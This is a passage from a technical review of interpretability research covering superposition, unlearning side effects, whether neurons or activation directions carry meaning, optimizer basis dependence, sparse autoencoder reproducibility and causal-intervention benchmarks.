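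Training the models to silence only B's output left the error on A unchanged, but mostly hid B instead of deleting it. After this training, the output for B ranked an input with B above one without it 50% of the time, no better than chance. Restoring a single bias raised this to 82%, close to the original 85%. Samanta and colleagues had frozen the weights that write features into the four dimensions during this training. When they also let those weights change at full speed, restoring the bias no longer helped.

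### Computing with shared neurons

Storing features in superposition is easier than computing with them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, hand-designed a one-layer network that checks, for every pair of m sparse features, whether both are present. The network needs only about m^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for tasks such as checking an arbitrary list of pairs, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. This limit does not apply to checking all pairs, because the weights need not record which pairs to check. The limit is far below the number of features that n dimensions can store, but it still allows a single neuron to take part in many computations.

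Researchers have disagreed about whether training produces networks that compute more functions than they have neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons that seemed to compute 100 functions, the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Bhagat and colleagues then showed, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, that the network's good score came from a noisy residual connection that unintentionally mixed other inputs into the target values. The advantage vanished without this mixing.

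Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the connection and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network computed 50 functions well and ignored the other 50. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each function used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. Zeroing all the neurons of one function would therefore remove at least one neuron used by up to about 54 of the other 99.

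The set of active neurons works as a code for the function. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one function's activation values onto a second function's neurons, the output switched to the second function every time. The particular sets hardly mattered, since a network built from artificial sets with little overlap had a loss only 1.12 times that of the trained network. So in this task, which neurons serve a function is largely an accident of training. The experiment shows that training can produce such codes, but it doesn't show that language models contain them, because they train on a different loss.

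### Entangled knowledge and collateral damage

If pieces of knowledge share neurons or directions, removing one should damage the others. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this for whole domains of knowledge in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. Earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning algorithm, but theirs kept both fixed and varied only how entangled the domains were in the model.

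Wybitul and colleagues trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. The knowledge to be forgotten was biology, 3.7% of the text. In every layer, they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for it. During one phase of training, biology articles could update only the reserved parts, and the model processed a tenth of all other articles with those parts switched off. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. This phase took up the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training, depending on the model. The longer it lasted, the more clearly the models' final-layer activations separated biology from other text, with the largest increase between 40% and 60%.

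They then ran three unlearning algorithms on every model, without giving the algorithms any information about the reserved parts:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology while lowering it on other text.
- Weight divergence regularization trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their original values.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) steers activations on biology text toward random directions and holds them in place on other text.

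Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. Under weighted gradient ascent, the loss on other text had risen about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones. Under weight divergence regularization, the ratio was only 1.3, and the error bars overlapped. Under RMU, the ratio was again about four, but RMU did very little damage to any model, and the 20% model broke the pattern by doing as well as the least entangled ones.

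The algorithms did nothing to protect neighboring subjects such as medicine and chemistry. In those subjects, the fourfold gap reappeared under weighted gradient ascent, but there was no clear ordering under RMU.

The experiment supports the idea that shared structure causes collateral damage, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may change more than entanglement. For example, the training is designed to concentrate biology in a few heads and neurons, which could by itself make unlearning easier. The experiment also doesn't isolate superposition, because it compares the activations of whole domains and doesn't count features per dimension.

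### Mixed neurons and clean ones

Because of superposition, a neuron that ablation shows to be necessary for refusal may also serve other functions. A researcher who wants to edit it also has to check unrelated behaviors, and the ones most at risk may be hard to find. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare or unimportant ones together does less harm to performance. An ordinary test set may contain few examples of the rare features.

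The amount of superposition also varies within and between models. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features per neuron using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many directions that are each rarely active. In the small language model Pythia-70M, feedforward layers held the most features and attention layers the fewest. The number peaked in an early layer, fell in the middle layers and then rose again. Small transformers that sort or reverse sequences had no more features than neurons, probably because these tasks don't have sparse features. The counts depend on the size of the autoencoder, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the counts themselves.

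Some neurons appear to have several functions only because researchers have misjudged what those neurons detect. A neuron that fires for both river banks and financial banks may be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) found that, in nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, the same word used in two senses produced more similar neuron activity than two different words with the same meaning. After a conservative correction for this effect, about a tenth of the GPT-2 neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic no longer counted as such.

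Other neurons have one clear role, and some recur from model to model. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) searched independently trained language models for pairs of neurons with closely matching activity on the same text. In models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many matched ones. The matched neurons became more selective as models grew, while the rest stayed unselective on average.

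One matched neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activation alone to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. An unmatched neuron that also fires on JavaScript scored 0.09. The matched neuron is an excellent detector of JavaScript, but they did not switch the neuron off in this test, so the result does not show how much the model's own handling of JavaScript depends on it.

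## The case that trained coordinates carry meaning

Defenders of the neuron basis argue that neurons are better axes than those given by a random rotation of the same space, because both the architecture and the usual training algorithm act on each coordinate separately. They accept that a layer could list its neurons in any order, and most accept that some neurons serve several purposes.

### What the nonlinearity fixes

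In the earlier two-unit example, we moved to new coordinates by subtracting the second entry of the hidden vector from the first, and the next weight matrix undid the change. With a ReLU between the two matrices, the next matrix can no longer undo it. ReLU leaves the hidden vector (1, 3) unchanged. In the new coordinates, the same vector is (−2, 3), which ReLU turns into (0, 3). Converting back to the original coordinates gives (3, 3) instead of (1, 3), so the change of coordinates is no longer a symmetry.

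Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a tanh network with one hidden layer is minimal, the function it computes determines its weights up to the order and signs of its neurons. A network is minimal if no network of this kind with fewer hidden units computes the same function. Minimality rules out neurons with zero outgoing weights, neurons with a constant output, and pairs of neurons that duplicate each other up to sign. In a minimal network, "some neuron has incoming weights (1, −2), up to sign" is therefore a fact about the function the network computes.

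However, unique weights do not imply that each neuron has a single purpose. A minimal tanh network's weights would be just as unique if every neuron mixed ten features. Elhage and colleagues use a weaker notion, the privileged basis, in which the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes by applying an operation that a rotation would disturb. The hidden units of a feedforward layer form such a basis, but the query and key dimensions of a standard attention head do not, because no nonlinearity separates the query and key matrices.

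### What the optimizer adds

Any preferred basis inside an attention head has to come from training, but gradient descent does not create one. If we rotate a head's query and key matrices together, their gradients rotate in the same way, so training from a rotated start produces a rotated copy of the original run. The usual Gaussian initialization is equally likely to produce any rotation of a given start. Every rotation of the trained head is therefore equally likely, and no query dimension is special on average.

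This argument fails for Adam, which divides each coordinate's step by the square root of a running average of that coordinate's squared gradient. On the first step, this reduces each nonzero gradient entry to its sign. Suppose the gradient is (5, 0). Ignoring the learning rate and the overall minus sign, Adam steps by (1, 0). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (3, 4), Adam steps by (1, 1), which is (1.4, −0.2) in the original coordinates. Gradient descent would take the same step in either coordinate system. Swapping the axes and flipping a sign doesn't change Adam's step, because the gradient becomes (0, −5) and Adam steps by (0, −1), which is the original step written in the new coordinates. Adam therefore depends on the basis, but only up to signed permutations.

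Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives a general test. Let a rotation Q turn the gradient matrix G into GQ. An update rule that uses only the current gradient respects all such rotations exactly when it has the form

H(GGᵀ) G,

where H is any matrix computed from GGᵀ. The product GGᵀ does not change, because (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ. Muon, a newer optimizer that equalizes the size of the update across the directions it contains, also respects rotations. Adam does not.

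Singh ran nine optimizers on a problem with the same rotational freedom as a query-key pair. The task was to recover a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from random measurements, writing the answer as a product UVᵀ. Infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, so the one that training finds depends on the optimizer. Four of the optimizers have updates that rotate with the coordinates: gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all coordinates. With each optimizer at its best learning rate, the worst run among these four had a relative error of 0.313, lower than the 0.337 of the best run among the five coordinate-wise optimizers, which include Adam.

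Singh attributes about 30% of this gap to basis dependence and the rest to Adam's uneven step sizes. Adam's average error was 0.570, against 0.201 for the version with a shared scale. The 30% estimate comes from a third version, which kept separate scales for different rows of the matrices but was rotation-equivariant, and had an average error of 0.461. On larger problems, the results of basis-dependent and basis-independent optimizers also overlapped. Shampoo often did worse than Adam, and signum, a coordinate-wise method, could do very well. Singh's test predicts whether an optimizer depends on the basis, but not how good its solution will be.

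Singh then trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The twins in each pair computed the same function at the start, but one had its query and key matrices rotated in every head. Both saw the same data in the same order. Under Adam, the rotated twins' outputs separated at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as the outputs of twins that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the rotated twins' query-key products differed by 56%. A rotation cannot change this product, so the heads had learned different solutions, not the same solution in two bases. Under plain gradient descent, the rotated twins stayed as close as the perturbed ones. Under Muon, the rotated twins drifted apart later in training, but so did the perturbed ones, which suggests that rounding error was the cause.

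These experiments show that Adam is sensitive to coordinates, but Singh did not examine whether individual query dimensions represented anything recognizable. The residual stream offers more direct evidence of alignment with coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated why residual activations take extreme values along the coordinate axes far more often than they would in a random basis. They ruled out LayerNorm and rounding error and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate. Singh's analysis makes that explanation more plausible. Still, a coordinate with extreme values does not necessarily represent a single concept, and if Adam causes the alignment, it may not appear in models trained with a different optimizer.

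### Small circuits of neurons

If the nonlinearity makes neurons special, a feedforward layer should look simpler just after the nonlinearity than after the outgoing weights have mixed the neurons into residual coordinates. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". At each point, the researchers estimated every unit's influence, kept the most influential units, held the rest at their average activation, and measured how much of the preference remained.

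Circuits built from neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than those built from the layers' outputs. With a better method of estimating influence, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and removing them eliminated it. (A neuron counts twice toward the 200 if it appears at two token positions.) Neuron circuits were also as small and accurate as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to find better units than neurons. The attention layers ran normally throughout, so the 200 neurons are not the complete mechanism.

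Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a two-step question, the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 influential neurons, they picked 23 by hand and grouped them into six clusters, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of five of the six clusters changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas cluster made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state.

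In all these examples, the researchers began with a task they had chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire instead searched 10 million prompts for groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions in Llama 3.1 8B (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026). They then tested each group on new prompts. A group passed if zeroing it changed the prediction substantially and zeroing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers left the prediction almost intact.

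One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model continue "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues measured the change in the next-word probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Zeroing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. When they instead kept these six, plus four neurons that rank among the most influential on over 20% of all prompts, and zeroed the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, the divergence was only 0.053.

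Removing neurons one at a time can mislead. In the same group, the strongest of the six neurons restores most of the behavior on its own, but removing any one of the six makes almost no difference, so single ablations would suggest that none of them matters. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

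Groups of at most 128 neurons passed the tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. When one group had to account for at least twelve layers, the figure fell to 3.3%. Many of the groups handle fixed phrases, formatting or single words. Shilov and colleagues found that only 3.7% of the groups they classified retrieve information or calculate. The search covered only activity at the last token and could have missed groups, so its failure on the other 90% of prompts does not refute the case for neurons. But the evidence is strongest for behaviors much simpler than deception or refusal.

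### How many neurons have one job

Small circuits can still consist of neurons with many other uses, but Cammarata, also at Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this is uncommon. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles" and estimates, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. On this view, most apparent polysemanticity arises because neurons come to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

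Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its feedforward blocks, or experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single role or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. A short written description of a neuron was enough to tell passages on which it fires from random text with 95% accuracy. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

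This sparsity is more encouraging as a share of neurons than as a count. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. A researcher who wants to explain one prediction therefore has more neurons to examine in a larger model.

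Neurons can also look more coherent when researchers study what they add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that promotes the word "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

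This makes the neuron easier to understand, but not necessarily safer to edit. Zeroing the "John" neuron to weaken the model's knowledge of password cracking would also remove the neuron's contribution to the model's answer about the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

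### Networks with fewer connections

Other researchers have trained networks to have coordinates that are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with an architecture close to GPT-2's but forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving each neuron with a few dozen connections. They then pruned the model to the parts needed for each of several simple, hand-made tasks, fixing every other unit at its average activation. The remaining circuits often contained neurons and residual coordinates that matched natural concepts, joined by a few easily interpreted connections.

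Forcing weights to zero also removes much of the freedom to rotate. A rotation would make most of the zeros nonzero, so the rotated model would violate the constraint. The constraint therefore favors particular coordinates in the residual stream and inside attention heads, where feedforward nonlinearities do not apply.

At a given model size, sparser weights make the model more interpretable but less capable, though larger models improve the trade-off. Gao and colleagues consider sparse models so expensive to train and run that they doubt anyone will ever pretrain a frontier model this way. They hope instead to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, and they report early attempts to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones.

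A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results on three language tasks but presents four lines of evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect how the full model works. A search for the smallest set of parts that can perform a task may find a shortcut that the full model never uses. Such a circuit would be easy to read, but it would not reliably predict the effects of editing the model.

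### Networks whose neurons keep their places

In an ordinary network, neuron 512 may play a different role each time someone trains the model from a new random start. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) designed networks with fewer symmetries and found that they could interpolate between the weights of independently trained copies without first matching up the neurons. This works only if neurons in the same position play similar roles.

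Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, worked out when such designs succeed. One approach blocks a different set of inputs for each neuron, so that no two neurons are formally interchangeable. This often accomplishes little on real data. When one pixel of an image is blocked from a neuron, correlated pixels usually supply the missing information, so two neurons can still trade roles with little effect on performance.

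Large fixed weights are more effective. Suppose one neuron has fixed incoming weights (10, 0) and another has (0, 10), and training adds adjustable weights to these. The layer needs one neuron with total weights (11, 0) and one with (0, 11). If each neuron takes the nearer role, the adjustable weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a combined squared size of 2. If they trade roles, the adjustable weights are (11, −10) and (−10, 11), and the combined squared size is 442. Training tends to favor small adjustable weights, so it will usually produce the first arrangement. Without the fixed weights, the combined squared size would be 242 for both arrangements.

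Bürgin and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. With large fixed weights, they could average independently trained simple networks without matching neurons, and to some degree deeper residual networks too. Averaging failed when they blocked inputs but set the fixed weights to zero, as it did for ordinary networks. The results also depended on the data. On artificial data that varied in only two dimensions, the average of two networks was 46.4 percentage points less accurate than the networks themselves, even with large fixed weights. With 32 dimensions, the drop was 6.1 points.

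If each neuron had the same position in every training run, a location found in one run would be easier to use in another, but a neuron could still serve several functions. Fixing some of the weights also limits what the network can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that when the fixed part dominates, a two-layer ReLU network stays close to one with random features and cannot approximate some functions well.

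### Single weights and attention dimensions

Most of this evidence concerns whole neurons and does not carry over to their individual weights. An incoming weight connects a neuron to one residual coordinate, so its meaning depends on both ends. The neuron from the start of this report has incoming weights (1, −2) and a weighted sum of 3 on the input (5, 1). In a model with RMSNorm whose gains have been moved into the neighboring matrices, we can rotate the residual stream so that the weights become (2.2, −0.4) and the input becomes (2.2, 4.6). The sum is still 3, and the neuron behaves exactly as before. But the first weight now has the larger magnitude instead of the second, so a list of the most important weights would change.

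There is even less evidence that individual dimensions inside an attention head carry meaning. The circuits that Arora and colleagues compared used neurons, residual coordinates and the outputs of attention layers, but not individual query or key dimensions. Singh's twins suggest that Adam can favor some bases within a head, and rotary encoding groups the dimensions into pairs, but neither shows that a single query dimension in an ordinary dense model has its own function.

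## The case for directions in activation space

A researcher who doubts that single coordinates carry meaning can instead describe a behavior by a direction, a vector along which a layer's activations shift when the behavior occurs. Several directions together span a subspace. This view is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode features as linear subspaces that need not line up with the coordinate axes (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

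A direction can involve thousands of coordinates, so the claim does not require any neuron to have a single function, and it still makes sense when features are in superposition. The claim is also easy to test. A researcher can change the activations along the direction while the model processes a prompt and see what happens to the answer, without changing the weights.

### How researchers find directions

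A linear probe classifies an activation vector h by a weighted sum of its entries. To detect refusal, a researcher fits a weight vector w, called the probe's direction, and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive when the model refuses and negative when it answers. The researcher then checks the probe on new prompts.

A difference-of-means steering vector is the average activation on one group of prompts minus the average on another. If the activations average (4, 1) on polite prompts and (1, 1) on rude ones, the steering vector v is (3, 0). During generation, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, an activation of (2, 5) becomes (3.5, 5). Subtracting the averages removes what the two groups share but keeps every difference between them, including accidental ones such as prompt length.

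Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They compute

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where σ is a nonlinear function that leaves most entries of z at zero. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and its reconstruction ĥ, usually with a penalty on the size of z. TopK autoencoders instead keep only the k largest entries. Each entry of z multiplies one column of W_dec, so the column is a direction and the entry is its strength on the current input. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained autoencoders that describe GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual vectors with 16,384 such features, 64 of them active at a time. To ablate a feature, a researcher subtracts its column, multiplied by its strength, from h.

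The last method trains a subspace to pass a causal test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrate the test with addition. The sum 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 does not. If a direction v of length 1 represents the carry, we can run the model on both sums and copy only that part of the activation from the second run into the first:

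h_new = h₁ + (v · h₂ − v · h₁) v.

The model should now answer 32 instead of 42. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts v by gradient descent to make such swaps produce the expected answer as often as possible. Researchers then report the interchange accuracy, the share of swaps on new pairs that give the expected answer.

### What a change of coordinates does to a direction

Directions do not depend on the choice of neurons as axes, but they still depend on the gauge. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), and the next layer reads the activations with weights (2, 5). It gets 2 from the first feature and 5 from the second. An invertible map can send the two directions to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.71. If the weights change to (2, 3) to undo the map, the layer still gets 2 from the first feature and 5 from the second. The angle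 between two features can therefore change without changing the function, as long as the dot product of each feature with the weights that read it stays the same.

A steering vector and a probe also change by different rules. Under the map D, a steering vector v becomes Dv, like any activation, while a probe's weights w become wD⁻¹, like the weights of the next layer. If both start as (1, 0), the steering vector may still be (1, 0) in the new coordinates while the probe becomes (1, −1). Their product is still 1, but they no longer point the same way, so their original alignment depended on the choice of coordinates.

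Projecting out a direction uses the same vector to measure and to subtract. In the original gauge, projecting out (1, 0) leaves the second feature intact. In the new gauge, it changes that feature from (1, 1) to (0, 1), so the next layer computes 3 instead of 5. To reproduce the original edit, we have to measure with (1, −1) and subtract along (1, 0). Autoencoders have a similar problem, because their training measures error by distance, and stretching an axis makes errors along it count for more.

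Cain measured how much such maps can change comparisons between inputs. For each input in the digit classifier and a small image network, Cain listed the ten nearest neighbors by cosine similarity before and after a change of basis. The number of neighbors in both lists divided by the number in either averaged 0.72, which corresponds to between eight and nine of the ten staying the same.

Cain could use any invertible map because only a linear layer followed. A transformer allows such freedom only inside attention heads, and rotary encoding restricts it further. We can still stretch each pair of query-key coordinates by its own factor, which is enough to change cosines. The permitted rescalings of feedforward neurons also change cosines. With ReLU, for instance, the hidden vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71, but if we scale up the first neuron tenfold, they become (10, 1) and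 (10, 0), with a cosine of 0.995.

The permutations, sign flips and rotations that normalization can allow in the residual stream all preserve lengths and angles, so they don't change cosines or projections. Researchers usually steer the residual stream, so the gauge objection is weak against their steering vectors.

### Parts of an activation that nothing reads

Even when a change of basis preserves angles, those angles can reflect parts of the activation that don't affect the output. Suppose two inputs produce the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we add a third neuron that has an activation of 5 on both inputs and outgoing weights of zero. The cosine between the vectors rises from 0 to 0.96, but the output stays the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that in networks with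 one hidden layer, adding such neurons, together with duplicating and rescaling neurons, can make the similarities between inputs nearly uncorrelated across two networks that compute the same function. Under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest norm makes the similarities unique again.

Steering vectors are not unique for the same reason. LayerNorm's mean subtraction turns both (7, 1) and (8, 2) into (3, −3), so in a model that uses it, we can add any multiple of the all-ones vector to a steering vector without changing its effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make the general argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Let J be the matrix that gives the first-order change in the model's output scores for a small change in the activation h. If Jv₀ = 0, then adding v or v + v₀ to h changes the scores by the same amount to first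 order.

The researchers' experiments are less convincing. In two language models, they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and sentiment. Trait classifiers' scores changed negligibly, by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other. But a random perpendicular direction need not satisfy Jv₀ = 0, and two vectors can produce similar scores because neither has much effect.

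### When a swap works for the wrong reason

Directions that don't affect the output can also make the swapping test's results misleading. Makelov and colleagues show this with a linear network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden units have values (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is x. Only the third unit contributes to it, because the first has an output weight of zero and the second is always zero.

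For the inputs 1 and 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing the third unit's value in the first run with its value from the second gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. But we get the same output by swapping along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third unit at all. The difference along v is 4/√2, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1), for an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap uses the difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second unit, which never varies in normal use.

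In GPT-2 Small, a feedforward layer's outgoing weights map 3,072 neurons to 768 residual coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that encodes which of two names in a sentence comes first. They trained one direction in a feedforward layer and another in the residual stream, then measured how much swapping the values along each direction between prompts reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the other name on average.

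| What they swapped | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole feedforward layer | −8% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 127.5% |

They concluded that the feedforward direction was an illusion and the residual one was real.

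In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test also rejects directions that everyone considers genuine. In the three-unit network, removing the unread part of the third unit's own direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also point out that swapping along the feedforward direction in GPT-2 flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that one component can matter without flipping answers by itself, because several components often share a signal. They had also acknowledged that the distinction in the small network is artificial, since a rotation can give the "illusory" direction the third unit's role.

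The reply refutes the test as a general definition of an illusion, but it does less to explain why one direction in GPT-2's feedforward layer had a large effect when replacing the whole layer had almost none. The layer may contain two real signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in as many layers as their argument predicts.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions, including patching and DAS, often push activations outside the model's natural distribution. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers knew which interventions relied on them. On a task that requires choosing "he" or "she", DAS trained on the altered models usually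 found the planted pathways. When the pathways made individual neurons behave abnormally, they accounted for most of the effect in 81–100% of successful swaps. Measuring how far a swap had moved the activations from natural ones did not help identify these cases.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful swaps on subject-verb agreement depended on this, but only after Liu and Chen excluded the directions that carried the genuine signal from their search. Their check is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unnatural, so these figures may be too low.

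### Whether autoencoders find the same features twice

If autoencoders discover the features a model uses, two training runs on the same activations should find the same features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) then tested larger TopK autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired features from two runs to maximize the overall similarity of their directions, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors.

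Two autoencoder training runs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of them, and runs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so being interpretable doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another run. Autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty shared more of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder offers a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the model's features.

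Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, though they compared only decoder vectors, a looser standard than Paulo and Belrose's. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

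The unstable features also occupied similar subspaces in every run, even though their individual directions differed. Much of the difference between runs may therefore come from the choice of axes within a shared subspace, just as different pairs of vectors can span the same plane. ReLU autoencoders had almost no unstable features, but at similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

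Similar directions do not guarantee similar effects, because two features can point the same way but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a formula for the difference between removing a feature and removing its match from another run, relative to the size of the first removal:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, ρ measures how well their strengths agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions are identical (c = 1) and equally strong (r = 1) but ρ is 0.5, the error is 1, the same as if the second edit had removed nothing.

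Li then compared how matched features affected the final output of two image models. In three settings, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs had similar effects, meaning that the squared difference between the two effects was at most a quarter of the first effect's squared size. No pair met this threshold when Li shuffled the matches or used autoencoders with random directions. Some features therefore support the same edit in both runs, but researchers have to check which ones.

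### Coordinates, learned features and trained subspaces compared

*MIB* compares these descriptions on the same tasks. In one task, the model answers questions about a city's continent, country or language, and a swap should change one of these attributes without affecting the others. The table shows interchange accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The last row comes from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a follow-up competition.

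| Description | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 53% | 47% | 47% |
| Selected principal components | 62% | 48% | 53% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 64% | 50% | 55% |
| Selected single coordinates | 68% | 53% | 58% |
| Trained subspace (DAS) | 75% | 58% | 63% |
| DAS with a nonlinearity | 84% | 70% | 72% |

Trained subspaces did better than single coordinates, which supports the case for directions, but autoencoder features did slightly worse than single coordinates. DAS, which trains the subspaces, had an advantage because it builds its directions for the attribute in question, while the other methods can only choose among existing units. Mueller and colleagues call single coordinates "neurons", but in this task they are coordinates of the residual stream, so the results don't contradict Arora and colleagues' finding that feedforward neurons give circuits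 as small as autoencoder features do.

No method did well on the carried one in addition. DAS reached 54% in Llama and 31% in Gemma 2, and Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma 2 results as no better than chance. They suggest that the models may not represent the carry, or may represent it nonlinearly.

The gains in the last row are harder to interpret. They come from a single team, and Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can learn the attribute instead of finding it in the model. A higher score shows better control over the answer but is not evidence that the model uses the same representation.

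### From one run to a lasting change

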